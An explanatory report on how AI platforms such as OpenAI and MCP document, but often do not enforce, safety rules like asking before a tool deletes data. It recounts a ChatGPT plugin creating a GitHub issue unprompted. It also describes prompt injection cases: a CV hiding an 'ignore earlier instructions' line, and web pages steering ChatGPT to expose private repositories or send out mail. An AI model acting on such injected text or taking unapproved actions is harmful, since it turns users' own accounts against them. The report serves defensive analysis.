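# Safety requirements that AI platforms document but do not enforce

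## What does it mean for a platform's safety rule to go unenforced?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can search a user's mail, edit a file or cancel a booking, often through software that other companies write and connect to the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for this software, including rules on privacy, honest descriptions and which actions need a person's approval. Some of these rules are enforced by technical controls that block forbidden actions. Others exist only as text on a web page, and an outside developer can ignore them until somebody notices.

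OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 of them that June. A later scheme, ChatGPT apps, began in October 2025. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. Enforcement can vary across such a collection even for a simple rule, such as requiring a person's approval before a tool deletes anything.

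### The path of a tool call

Four parties are involved. The platform is the company or project, such as OpenAI, that runs the AI product and writes its rules. The host is the application, such as ChatGPT, that runs the model, shows prompts to the user and carries out tool calls. The integrator is the outside developer who connects software to the host, and the user is the person typing. A tool is a function the model can call to read data or take an action. A plugin is a package that gives the host new tools. Anthropic calls a connected server a "connector".

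Suppose a user keeps notes with an online service and wants ChatGPT to delete last year's drafts. The first safeguards apply before the user makes the request. The platform may have reviewed the notes plugin before listing it in the directory, the public catalogue from which users install plugins. The user then signs in to the notes service and grants the plugin certain permissions. If the user grants only permission to read, no later mistake can cause a deletion.

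Next, the host fetches a list of tools from the integrator's server. Many hosts do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and inputs. The host can leave out a tool at this point if it has no reason to trust it.

The host gives these definitions to the model along with the user's message, and the model responds with a tool call that names the delete tool and the notes to delete. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the model only produces this request, and the application's own code has to execute it. Before executing the request, the host can show the user which notes would be deleted and wait for approval, or it can refuse the request.

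If the host sends the call, the integrator's server can check that the inputs make sense and that this user's permissions cover deletion, and reject the call if either check fails. If the server doesn't reject the call, the notes service carries out the deletion. The result goes back through the host to the model, which writes a reply or makes another call.

An integrator depends on the platform to ask users for confirmation. Iqbal and colleagues pointed out that users and plugins hardly ever interact directly, apart from logging in, because the platform sits between them. Under the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, a server can answer a call by requesting more input, so an integrator could ask the user to confirm an action, but the host still has to display the request. MCP's architecture page accordingly makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent.

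### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

These checkpoints matter more because the model may act on someone else's wishes instead of the user's. The main reason is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside content as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter doesn't notice the line, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV and may comply.

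Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fully fixed by letting programs pass the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence of text, which can contain both the developer's instructions and sentences from a CV. Developers can train models to prioritize the right instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for attacks. David C expects these measures to reduce the risk but doubts that they will ever remove it.

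Security engineers named the wider problem decades before chatbots. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and could not keep them apart.

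A model with a delete tool is in a similar position. It acts with the permissions of the user's account, but the text it reads may come from a stranger's email. David C calls such a model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan as though an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. The post therefore recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of the model's output.

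"Ask before deleting" can be implemented as a request to the model or as a check in the host's code, though the two look alike in documentation. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* page for integrators suggests tool descriptions with wording such as "Do not use to delete records". This is a request to the model, and injected text can compete with it. The page also recommends human confirmation for irreversible operations. If the host's code displays the confirmation and holds the call until the user responds, injected text cannot bypass that step. It may still lead the model to propose the wrong deletion, so the user has to read the confirmation before responding.

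### Five levels of enforcement

Platforms can put very different amounts of work into enforcing the same written rule. For a rule that plugins must ask before deleting, the levels of enforcement range as follows.

1. Stated: the platform publishes the rule and does nothing more.
2. Attested: the integrator declares that the plugin asks before deleting, and the platform takes the integrator's word for it.
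3. Checked at listing: the platform examines the plugin for this behavior before it appears in the directory.
4. Rechecked after listing: the platform examines it again later, on a schedule or whenever it changes.
5. Enforced at runtime: the host blocks each deletion until the user approves, whatever the integrator has built.

At level 2, the platform can hold the integrator to a promise, but it has not observed the plugin. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, integrators complete policy attestations when they submit a plugin for review. The review itself belongs to level 3, where the question is what the reviewer examines. For plugins that connect to a server, OpenAI asks integrators for five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. In its sample file for an imaginary notes plugin, one of the three is "Delete all my notes."

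Other checks cover something related to the rule but not the rule itself. Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, a help page, attributes 30% of rejections to missing tool annotations, which are labels integrators use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or able to destroy data. A reviewer can confirm that a label is present without checking whether the user is asked before data is deleted. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* warn that annotations do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations. So a platform can enforce labels strictly and still leave "ask before deleting" at level 1.

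Level 4 exists because a plugin's tools usually run on the integrator's own server, where the integrator can change them the day after approval. OpenAI now scans listed servers daily. When its checks flag a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved definition, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes. But the material OpenAI shows integrators when it holds a change is tool metadata. If the scans check only metadata, they would be unlikely to detect an integrator rewriting the code behind a tool while leaving its metadata alone.

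The clearest statement of level 5 is in OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which says that ChatGPT requires user confirmation before it carries out a write action on an outside service. OpenAI describes the same safeguard for custom apps, which organizations connect themselves and OpenAI does not vet. A product can therefore have level 5 without level 3, so a platform does not have to reach the levels in order. Runtime enforcement is also adjustable. According to the whitepaper, business administrators can choose when ChatGPT asks for confirmation, from before every read and write to only before important or sensitive actions, or less often still.

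The host must also be able to identify which tools delete. If it relies on the integrator's label, a delete tool labeled read-only runs without a confirmation prompt, so the control at level 5 depends on a promise at level 2. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, presumably because of such cases.

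Removal after a complaint can accompany any of the five levels. OpenAI reserves the right to remove approved plugins that it later finds in violation, and in 2023 it removed one named Chat with Code from its store after a security researcher's disclosure. Removal counts as a remedy rather than a sixth level because it protects future users but does not help the person whose notes are already gone.

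A rule is unenforced, then, when the platform does nothing beyond level 2 to back it. Whether a rule is enforced depends on what the platform does, not on whether integrators comply. Every plugin in a directory might ask before deleting even though nobody checks, and a plugin that deletes without asking might get past a platform that checks daily.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

A rule's wording determines what counts as breaking it. Technical standards use three capitalized words for this, and most follow the definitions in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a memo for the body that writes internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, provided the implementer first understands and weighs the full implications. MAY marks something optional.

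If a standard reads "hosts MUST ask before deleting", a host that deletes without asking does not conform. With SHOULD, the same host can still conform if its makers had a good reason not to ask. With MAY, asking is optional, so the host conforms either way. None of these words determines whether anyone checks, so a MUST can stay at level 1 indefinitely while a platform enforces a SHOULD at runtime. MCP uses SHOULD for the safeguard at issue here, a human who can deny tool calls, and its specification acknowledges that the protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles".

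Bradner also warned that the security effects of skipping a requirement "may be very subtle", and advised authors to spell them out because most implementers were not part of the discussion that produced the text. Platform policies word their requirements more loosely than standards do. OpenAI's plugin guidelines use "must" and "should" in lower case without defining them, so an integrator has to work out from context how much discretion "should" allows.

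### What a rule on paper still does

A rule can still influence developers when the platform doesn't enforce it, because many integrators want to behave well and don't know how. Iqbal and colleagues stressed that the risky behavior they found in plugins might come from bugs or poor practice rather than intent. A developer in that position may need only a plain instruction to get human confirmation before anything irreversible.

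The written rule also gives the platform grounds to act. Anthropic's directory terms let it remove software from its directories at any time and for any reason, so it hardly needs a specific rule to do so. But a published rule lets developers anticipate removal and gives users something to cite when they complain.

A developer who submits software warrants to Anthropic that the software complies with the directory policy, and agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from it. Under the same terms, Anthropic may test the software at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" it. Between the two, liability for a broken rule therefore falls largely on the developer, whether or not Anthropic checked the software. Users are not party to these terms, and some may take "plugins must ask before deleting" to mean that plugins do ask.

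### Judging enforcement from outside

Suppose a researcher finds a listed plugin that deletes data without asking for confirmation. The platform may never have reviewed it, or a reviewer may have missed the problem, granted an exception, or approved a compliant version that the integrator later changed. The public listing would look the same in each case. Outsiders almost never see the plugins a platform rejects, so they can't work out how often review succeeds. Even Anthropic's 30% figure is a share of rejections, published without the number of rejections or submissions.

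Iqbal and colleagues studied the 2023 plugin store without seeing OpenAI's review process itself. They could show what the store contained, because they could download every plugin's description files and try out the suspicious ones. Their judgment that OpenAI had a "frail review process" and did not fully enforce its own restrictions drew partly on anecdotes and the experience of some developers. One plugin vendor told them that it had reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The evidence supports a fairly strong suspicion that the review was weak.

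Developers who submit plugins see a little more, but often only whether their plugin was approved. In a forum thread from when the plugin store was open, *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note*, one developer complained that OpenAI applied its store rules inconsistently, because a plugin from the automation company Zapier seemed to do things that had got other plugins removed. The developer had inferred this from debugging windows and a web address. OpenAI may or may not have had a reason for any difference in treatment.

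Runtime enforcement is easier to test, since anyone with an account can request a deletion and see whether the host requires confirmation first, but the result may hold only for one device or one set of settings. In another thread, *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, the developer of an app named Isocarto reported that on the web and on iPhones, ChatGPT showed a confirmation window for destructive tools, which then worked. On Android no window appeared and the call failed. The developer's server had no record of the attempted deletion, which suggested that it had been blocked on OpenAI's side. Whether a tester concluded that ChatGPT forbids such deletions or only requires confirmation would therefore have depended on the device.

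## What happened to OpenAI's 2023 rule that plugins must ask the user first?

In 2023 OpenAI told developers that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user first. But its store carried at least one such plugin, Chat with Code. OpenAI removed it only after one user's accident with it reached the front page of a popular technology forum. The plugin store closed in 2024, and different rules apply now.

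### The rule and its background

OpenAI had reason to want a confirmation step from the start. Before launching plugins in March 2023, it had testers look for ways to misuse them. *ChatGPT plugins*, the launch announcement, reports that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI wrote that it was using these findings to restrict risky plugin behavior and to make it clearer to users when a plugin was operating. It also released plugins gradually, starting with those from twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier.

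OpenAI placed its most concrete restrictions on the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Its code interpreter ran programs in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI called third-party plugins "a safety-first method" of connecting its models to the outside world, but it described no comparable limit on what they could do. Their developers supplied a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, descriptions, web address, sign-in method and contact details. OpenAI's example manifest had no field for marking an operation as destructive or as needing approval, so ChatGPT could not have used that file to determine which calls to hold for the user's approval.

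In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use a web page to steal a user's email through ChatGPT. ChatGPT opened the page with a browsing plugin called WebPilot, and text on the page led the model to fetch the latest email through Zapier's plugin and send its contents to an outside address (Willison, 2023, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*).

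OpenAI later added a confirmation requirement to its published criteria for the store, and Rehberger felt "slightly responsible" for the change. In *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a post on the blog Embrace the Red, Rehberger reported that OpenAI would now refuse to list plugins that took actions without requiring the user to confirm first.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, contains similar wording. Dariel asked why OpenAI had rejected a plugin that made videos, and another user, who did not work for OpenAI, replied with a list of criteria that might explain it. One was that the plugin "enforces user confirmation before taking an action", with Zapier as an example. The next was that plugins that take actions in the world must use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their account on another site without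 sharing their password.

OpenAI did reject plugins. It told Dariel that it could not approve plugins that generated images or videos at that time. A reviewer can recognize a video generator from its description, but has to connect an account and get a plugin to act to find out whether it asks first.

The rule required plugins to ask the user first, although they had almost no direct contact with users inside ChatGPT. Zapier got around this by sending users to its own website to approve each request. In the forum post *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, another developer, Saif, thought this made a plugin worse to use and asked for a middle way, especially for plugins with access to email, but nobody had one. One person directed Saif to OpenAI's careers page. Another suggested a commercial product that detects prompt injection, and added that if easy solutions existed, they would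 already be in use.

OpenAI acknowledged the underlying problem in *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023), writing that untrusted data from a tool could instruct a model to do things nobody intended and that the company was working to mitigate this. Meanwhile, it advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users before the model bought something, emailed someone, published a post or did anything else with consequences outside the application. The advice was for people building their own applications on OpenAI's models. They could add a confirmation step because they control what their users see, but plugin developers had no such control over ChatGPT.

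### Rehberger's sample

Rehberger suspected that OpenAI was not enforcing the new rule and looked for listed plugins that broke it, first downloading the metadata of all 445 plugins then in the store and picking out the 51 that used OAuth. A manifest showed how a plugin signed users in but not whether it asked them before acting, so Rehberger used OAuth as a rough sign that a plugin could act on a user's behalf or access their personal data. Over several weeks, Rehberger "sampled a few" and found more that an attacker could misuse.

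Rehberger named the flaw cross plugin request forgery after an older attack on web browsers. In that attack, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in, and that site treats the request as the user's own. In ChatGPT, text that arrives through one plugin makes the model call a second plugin, which has permission to use the victim's account. Depending on the plugin, an attacker could obtain personal information, steal secrets or run code on a remote machine.

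The post's main example was Chat with Code, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to a user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. In Rehberger's demonstration, ChatGPT opened a malicious page and then used the plugin to make all of the user's private repositories public. The page's author could also have taken private code or created new repositories. The plugin broke OpenAI's rule by not requiring the user to approve any of these actions.

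It is much harder to tell how common such plugins were. Rehberger did not report how many plugins were in the sample or how many failed, and chose them from the group most likely to have the problem, OAuth plugins, which made up about 11% of the store. Violations could have exceeded that share, because a developer who ignored the confirmation rule might also have ignored the OAuth rule. But a vulnerable plugin did not necessarily break the confirmation rule. If it could only read data, its developer could argue that it never took an action.

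A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI may have approved some of these plugins before adopting the rule, which was new. Reviewers might have been applying it to new submissions, and OpenAI's failure would then be that it didn't recheck the older plugins. Rehberger's complaint that OpenAI was continuing to add vulnerable plugins counts against this explanation, but the post gives no approval date for Chat with Code or any other plugin.

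Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times over several months, with little or no response. It is unclear whether any of those messages mentioned Chat with Code, so they don't show that OpenAI was privately warned about that plugin. Rehberger also wrote to plugin developers, some of whom never answered. Some of the web addresses developers had provided led to missing pages. Dead links are easy to detect automatically, so these are a small sign that OpenAI was not rechecking even the simplest parts of a listing.

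In the post, Rehberger acknowledged that plugins were still in beta and did not accuse OpenAI of bad faith. He asked the company to enforce its review, list fewer and better plugins, and fix the problem in ChatGPT itself.

### The removal of Chat with Code

A Reddit user posted that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue (a note attached to a project, often to report a bug) "by itself". According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, comments on the post established that the user had enabled two plugins together, Chat with Code and Link Reader. The issue appeared to be an accident rather than an attack, and the model may have created it simply because that seemed helpful. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code from the store for failing to require user confirmation.

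Given the timing, publicity most likely led OpenAI to remove Chat with Code, although OpenAI may already have been looking into the plugin. OpenAI evidently thought the rule applied to plugins already in the store, so it had grounds to remove Chat with Code as soon as the rule took effect, even if the plugin had entered the store before then.

Rehberger noted that other plugins were still vulnerable after the removal, but this was only a day after the Hacker News discussion, too soon to know whether OpenAI would check the rest of the store.

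Rehberger's demonstrations all involved an attacker, but the accident showed that the rule could also protect users from a model's mistakes in ordinary conversations. If the plugin had sent the user to a web page to approve the issue, as Zapier's did, the user could have declined.

### Problems the rule did not cover

Even full compliance would have left some users exposed, because the rule applied to plugins "taking an action", and many people would not count reading as an action. This gap matters less in the older browser attack, where the attacker can usually trigger a request but cannot see the reply. ChatGPT does receive the reply, and Embrace the Red pointed out that it had several ways to send the data to an attacker's server. Rehberger's email demonstration in May had worked this way, using the plugin from Zapier, the company named as an example of good practice in the forum list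 of criteria. Presumably Zapier either added its approval step after the demonstration or did not at first apply it to reading mail.

Iqbal and colleagues developed a framework that considers how each party to a plugin system could use its capabilities and responsibilities to attack the others. They built a list of possible attacks step by step and applied it to OpenAI's store, where they found plugins that showed the potential for the kinds of problem on the list.

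They also noted that plugins communicate with the platform and its users in natural language, which can be interpreted imprecisely. Someone reviewing a plugin for listing therefore can't be sure from its description when the model will call it. The unwanted GitHub issue is an example of a call the user did not expect. The study appeared in conference proceedings in October 2024, after the store it examined had closed.

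Other flaws lay in how users signed in. On 13 March 2024, Salt Security (2024), a company that sells API security, published three kinds of vulnerability that its researchers had found, all caused by faulty use of OAuth.

The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. An attacker could send a signed-in user a link that, when clicked, installed the attacker's plugin on the user's account without asking for confirmation. ChatGPT might then forward the user's messages to that plugin. This flaw existed while OpenAI was asking plugins to get confirmation before they acted.

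The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that many developers used to build plugins. PluginLab did not properly check who was requesting access, so an attacker could take over a victim's plugin account without the victim clicking anything. Salt's researchers demonstrated this on AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about code on GitHub. An attacker could have used the flaw to read private repositories. Several plugins relied on PluginLab, and all of them were vulnerable.

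The third vulnerability affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. These plugins did not check the address to which they sent a user's sign-in credentials. An attacker could therefore substitute another address in a link, and the plugin would send the credentials there when the user clicked it.

A confirmation prompt would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting the PluginLab flaw, because the attacker would have been the one using ChatGPT and could have approved every request. The affected plugins also nominally met the criterion that plugins taking actions use OAuth, so a reviewer who checked only whether OAuth was present would have passed them.

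Private disclosure went much better for Salt Security than it had for Rehberger. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* reports that Salt notified OpenAI and the plugin developers in July and September 2023. Salt described the fixes as quick and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. One likely reason is that engineers already knew how to repair faulty OAuth, whereas nobody had a complete fix for prompt injection. Even without one, OpenAI could have removed plugins that broke its confirmation rule.

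In TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, the analyst Daniel Kennedy of 451 Research agreed that the redirect flaw Salt reported was real and needed fixing, but called it a well-known problem of the kind that every new technology goes through. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, described exploitation as "very theoretical" for now, though he expected attackers to manage it eventually. Salt still wanted OpenAI to clarify its sign-in documentation, arguing that developers might have avoided some of the flaws if they had known the risks. OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

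### The end of the plugin store

OpenAI was already phasing out plugins when Salt published. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins* reports that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023. OpenAI was instead promoting custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that developers can adapt and publish. Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, told one unhappy developer that plugins weren't going away "yet".

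The reasons seem to have been commercial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an interviewer that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning not enough people wanted them. OpenAI later asked for the interview to be taken down. Neither Altman nor Kilpatrick mentioned security in these remarks.

According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them from 19 March 2024, six days after Salt's announcement. Existing conversations could continue until 9 April. Custom GPTs could still connect to outside services through actions, and Salt had already found vulnerabilities there too. Balmas told TechTarget that custom GPTs were "better secured than plugins, but definitely not hermetic".

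## Why does the Model Context Protocol recommend safeguards it cannot compel?

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can recommend that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but they can't compel it, because the refusal has to happen in software they don't run. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 as an open standard, and many other developers now build hosts and servers that use it. OpenAI had more control over ChatGPT plugins in 2023. It wrote the plugin rules, ran the store and built ChatGPT, so it could have made ChatGPT hold every risky call until the user approved it.

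### What MCP standardizes

MCP sets the format of the messages that hosts and servers exchange, so the developer of a notes service can write one server instead of a separate integration for each AI application. According to Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), its designers took some of the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which gave code editors a common way to support many programming languages.

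Servers can enforce rules about format because violations are visible in the message itself. If a host sends a request in a version of MCP that the server doesn't support, the server rejects it with an error, which the host's developer will probably notice.

Approval happens inside the host, before it sends a tool call. The call contains the tool's name, its inputs, and technical details such as the protocol version, but it has no standard field to show that a person approved it. The notes service would therefore receive the same request to delete last year's drafts whether the user approved it or never saw it. Adding such a field would not help much, since a host could fill it in without asking anybody.

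MCP also leaves the design of the host open. Its current page on tools states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so a host may be a chat window with a user watching or an automated workflow with no user interface. This is probably why human approval is a SHOULD, since a MUST would put every unattended agent in breach of the standard.

The maintainers described this divide in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which isolates the agent so that it can do only limited damage. Businesses that adopt MCP tend to want more information about each tool's risks than the protocol now provides.

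### The approval clause from 2024 to 2026

The Model Context Protocol specification of 5 November 2024 has a clause on human approval, which states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. The clause also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when the model uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. The versions of June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 repeat the clause word for word.

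Further down, the same page sets stricter security requirements for integrators than for hosts. Servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. Hosts SHOULD ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, log the use of tools, and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent leaks. In the email theft that Rehberger demonstrated in 2023, a user who saw the inputs might have noticed their own mail being sent to a stranger. A host usually can't inspect the code on an integrator's server, so the stronger wording for servers doesn't make their duties any easier to verify.

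The specification's overview page states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", which seems to go further than the clause. But the "must" is in lower case, and the same page explains that such words have their defined force only in capitals. Under that convention, the sentence isn't an absolute requirement, though a developer could easily read it as one. A 2026 draft of the protocol keeps the same wording.

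The July 2026 revision changed much of the protocol but left this clause as it was. The maintainers removed the opening handshake and the sessions that linked one request to the next, so any copy of a server can now answer any request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the official list of differences from the previous version, has no entry on human approval or tool annotations. However, one change helps integrators who want to ask for approval themselves.

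In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol added elicitation, which lets servers send questions to users. Originally, the connection had to stay open while the user answered, which was awkward for services that keep no session data. Now the server can reply to a tool call with a result marked "input_required" and a question. The host collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

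In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says Supabase had wanted to support elicitation but could not do so easily because its server keeps no sessions. With the new method, its tools can prompt the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

The notes service could use the same method to hold each deletion until it receives an acceptance. Plugin developers had nothing like this inside ChatGPT in 2023. But using it is optional (a MAY), so an integrator can leave it out. An integrator who does ask still has to trust the host, because an acceptance from the host's own code would look the same as one from a person. If the host doesn't support elicitation, a careful integrator may have to refuse the deletion.

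The 2026 release also includes MCP Apps, an official extension that lets servers supply interactive screens for the host to display. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, an action started from one of these screens goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call. An integrator therefore can't use its own screens to bypass a host's confirmation step, but this protects users only if the host has one.

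### Labels that integrators write for their own tools

A host needs information about which tools are risky to ask for approval at the right moments. Since March 2025, MCP has let integrators provide this information by attaching annotations to their tools. The three annotations that matter most for safety are true-or-false labels.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | If the label is missing | What a host might do when it is true |
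|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | Assume false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy data, not just add to it | Assume true | Show a warning first |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Assume true | Check the results for untrusted content |

A host that follows these defaults assumes the worst about an unlabeled tool. In the Model Context Protocol post, the maintainers acknowledged that many servers come without labels and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

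A wrong label does the most harm when it makes a tool look safer than it is. The integrator writes both the label and the tool's code, and nothing in MCP compares them. "An untrusted server can lie", the maintainers wrote, and can delete a user's files with a tool it has labeled read-only. An honest integrator can also mislabel a tool, for example by labeling it read-only, later adding a feature that deletes empty notes, and forgetting to change the label. Integrators also have some incentive to label tools read-only, because those tools may interrupt users less often.

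Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought tool annotations would be very useful if hosts could trust them, but wondered what a host could do with annotations it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The maintainers eventually called every annotation a hint, required hosts to distrust hints by default, and let each host decide how much weight to give them based on the information it had about the server.

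Tool annotations are one of the places where the specification uses MUST. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, adds that hosts should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. But each host decides which servers to trust, and the maintainers reported that most hosts trust any server that is installed. On those hosts, a malicious server becomes trusted as soon as somebody installs it, so the MUST protects almost nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic check annotations before listing software in their own directories, but MCP itself has no reviewer.

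Even accurate labels would leave out the risk that comes from the model using certain tools together. The maintainers cited Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that began with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event and combined a calendar server with a tool that runs code. A user might reasonably install each of these tools separately, and the calendar tool's label can't show that the other tool is present.

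The maintainers advised using annotations to improve what users see and relying on deterministic controls for guarantees. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, for example, a host should restrict the tool's network access. As of March 2026, hosts made limited use of annotations even for display, and none let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production was a read-only mode that GitHub offers, which about 17% of its users had enabled.

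Several developers have proposed new annotations, including ones for secrets and untrusted output. In April 2026 the maintainers chartered a group with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI to consider these proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists how annotations relate to human approval among its open questions. The group can only make recommendations, and the July revision did not change the annotations.

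### How much of the specification is binding

About half the clauses in the protocol's June 2025 specification are optional. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 clauses, of which 137 (49.8%) contain a MUST and 138 (50.2%) do not. The paper's text gives 49.8% as the optional share, but this appears to be a mistake, since by its own counts that is the share with a MUST.

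Another 78 of the 137 apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a server uses a particular type of connection. That leaves 59 clauses, or 21.5% of all clauses in the specification, that bind every implementation. Yang and colleagues describe the remaining 78.5% as optional, which goes too far, because a server that uses the relevant type of connection has to follow the conditional rule like any other MUST. Only about half of the specification consists of recommendations and permissions, including the clause on human approval.

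Yang and colleagues say MCP recommends many safeguards instead of requiring them because it has to serve many kinds of agents. For example, the specification recommends that a server notify hosts when its list of tools changes. An agent whose tools never change doesn't need these notices, so requiring them would create needless work for its developers. The researchers still recommend changing a small set of security clauses from SHOULD to MUST.

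If the maintainers did this for human approval, customers and directories could ask for conformance in clearer terms, but the maintainers still couldn't see whether a host asked its users for approval.

### Gaps in the official libraries

Most developers use an official software development kit (SDK), a code library that handles Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages for them. The Model Context Protocol announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the four main SDKs. If an SDK omits a check, software built on it also lacks that check unless its developers add it themselves.

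Yang and colleagues converted the code of all ten official SDKs into a common format that recorded each function and the conditions under which other code called it. For each clause, a language model then found the relevant code and judged whether it did what the clause required. When unsure, the model searched again with new keywords. The 2,750 checks cost about $542 and flagged 1,270 clauses as missing, from 80 in the Go library to more than 200 in the PHP one.

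Three experts reviewed a sample of 400 judgments and agreed with 86% of the flags they checked. Agreement was lowest for Python, where seven of the 20 flags were wrong. If the overall rate holds for the rest, around 1,100 of the gaps are real. Some of these may be unavoidable, because an SDK can give developers a convenient place to add an approval step but can't make them show it to users.

A stronger keyword made no visible difference to whether an SDK implemented a clause. The model flagged 275 of the 590 checks on unconditional MUSTs (47%) and 995 of the other 2,160 (46%). The paper gives two different totals for PHP, but the discrepancy is too small to change this result. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that SDK developers mostly follow the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. Fewer of the missing clauses are mandatory only because there are fewer mandatory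 clauses to miss.

The danger these gaps pose is harder to judge. A language model judged 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps exploitable, so its judgments do little to separate serious gaps from harmless ones. The paper's leading example is also weaker than it first appears. The TypeScript SDK automatically notifies hosts when a server's tools change, but the Python SDK did not. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious server could use this omission to change a tool's description unnoticed. But the developer of a malicious server could suppress the notice in either SDK. A host would do better to compare the new list of tools with the old one.

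The maintainers' response is better evidence that some of the problems matter. The researchers submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. One of the five concerned a MUST requirement about where a host may send a user's sign-in credentials. Maintainers also said many reports fitted an open proposal for conformance testing, and invited the researchers to contribute tests.

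In July 2026, *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the Python and TypeScript SDKs and compared an early version of the official test suite with its own method. Software compared the specification's machine-readable rules, such as the permitted range of a number, directly with each SDK's code. For rules written in prose, a language model looked for missing checks. The researchers then tested each suspected gap, usually by giving the SDK data it should reject.

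The Python SDK had 13 confirmed gaps and the TypeScript SDK had 19, which the SDK developers reproduced. Both SDKs had still passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite. The suite mainly sends well-formed messages, so it seldom tests whether an SDK rejects bad ones.

Only five of the 39 gaps that the language model suggested survived this testing, compared with 27 of the 44 that came from direct comparison. This calls for some caution about the earlier study's 1,270 flags, which also came from a language model reading code, although that study's human reviewers agreed with most of the flags they saw.

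Most of the confirmed gaps look modest. Of the 27 found by direct comparison, 21 were missing format checks, such as a check that a web address is valid. Sun and colleagues sent harmless malformed data to 32 public servers to see whether software in use had the same problem. All 32 accepted two malformed web addresses in the descriptive information that a host sends when it connects. However, 15 of the 21 servers that supported resource requests rejected one with a malformed identifier, so some servers evidently had checks of their own.

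### Approval steps in real applications

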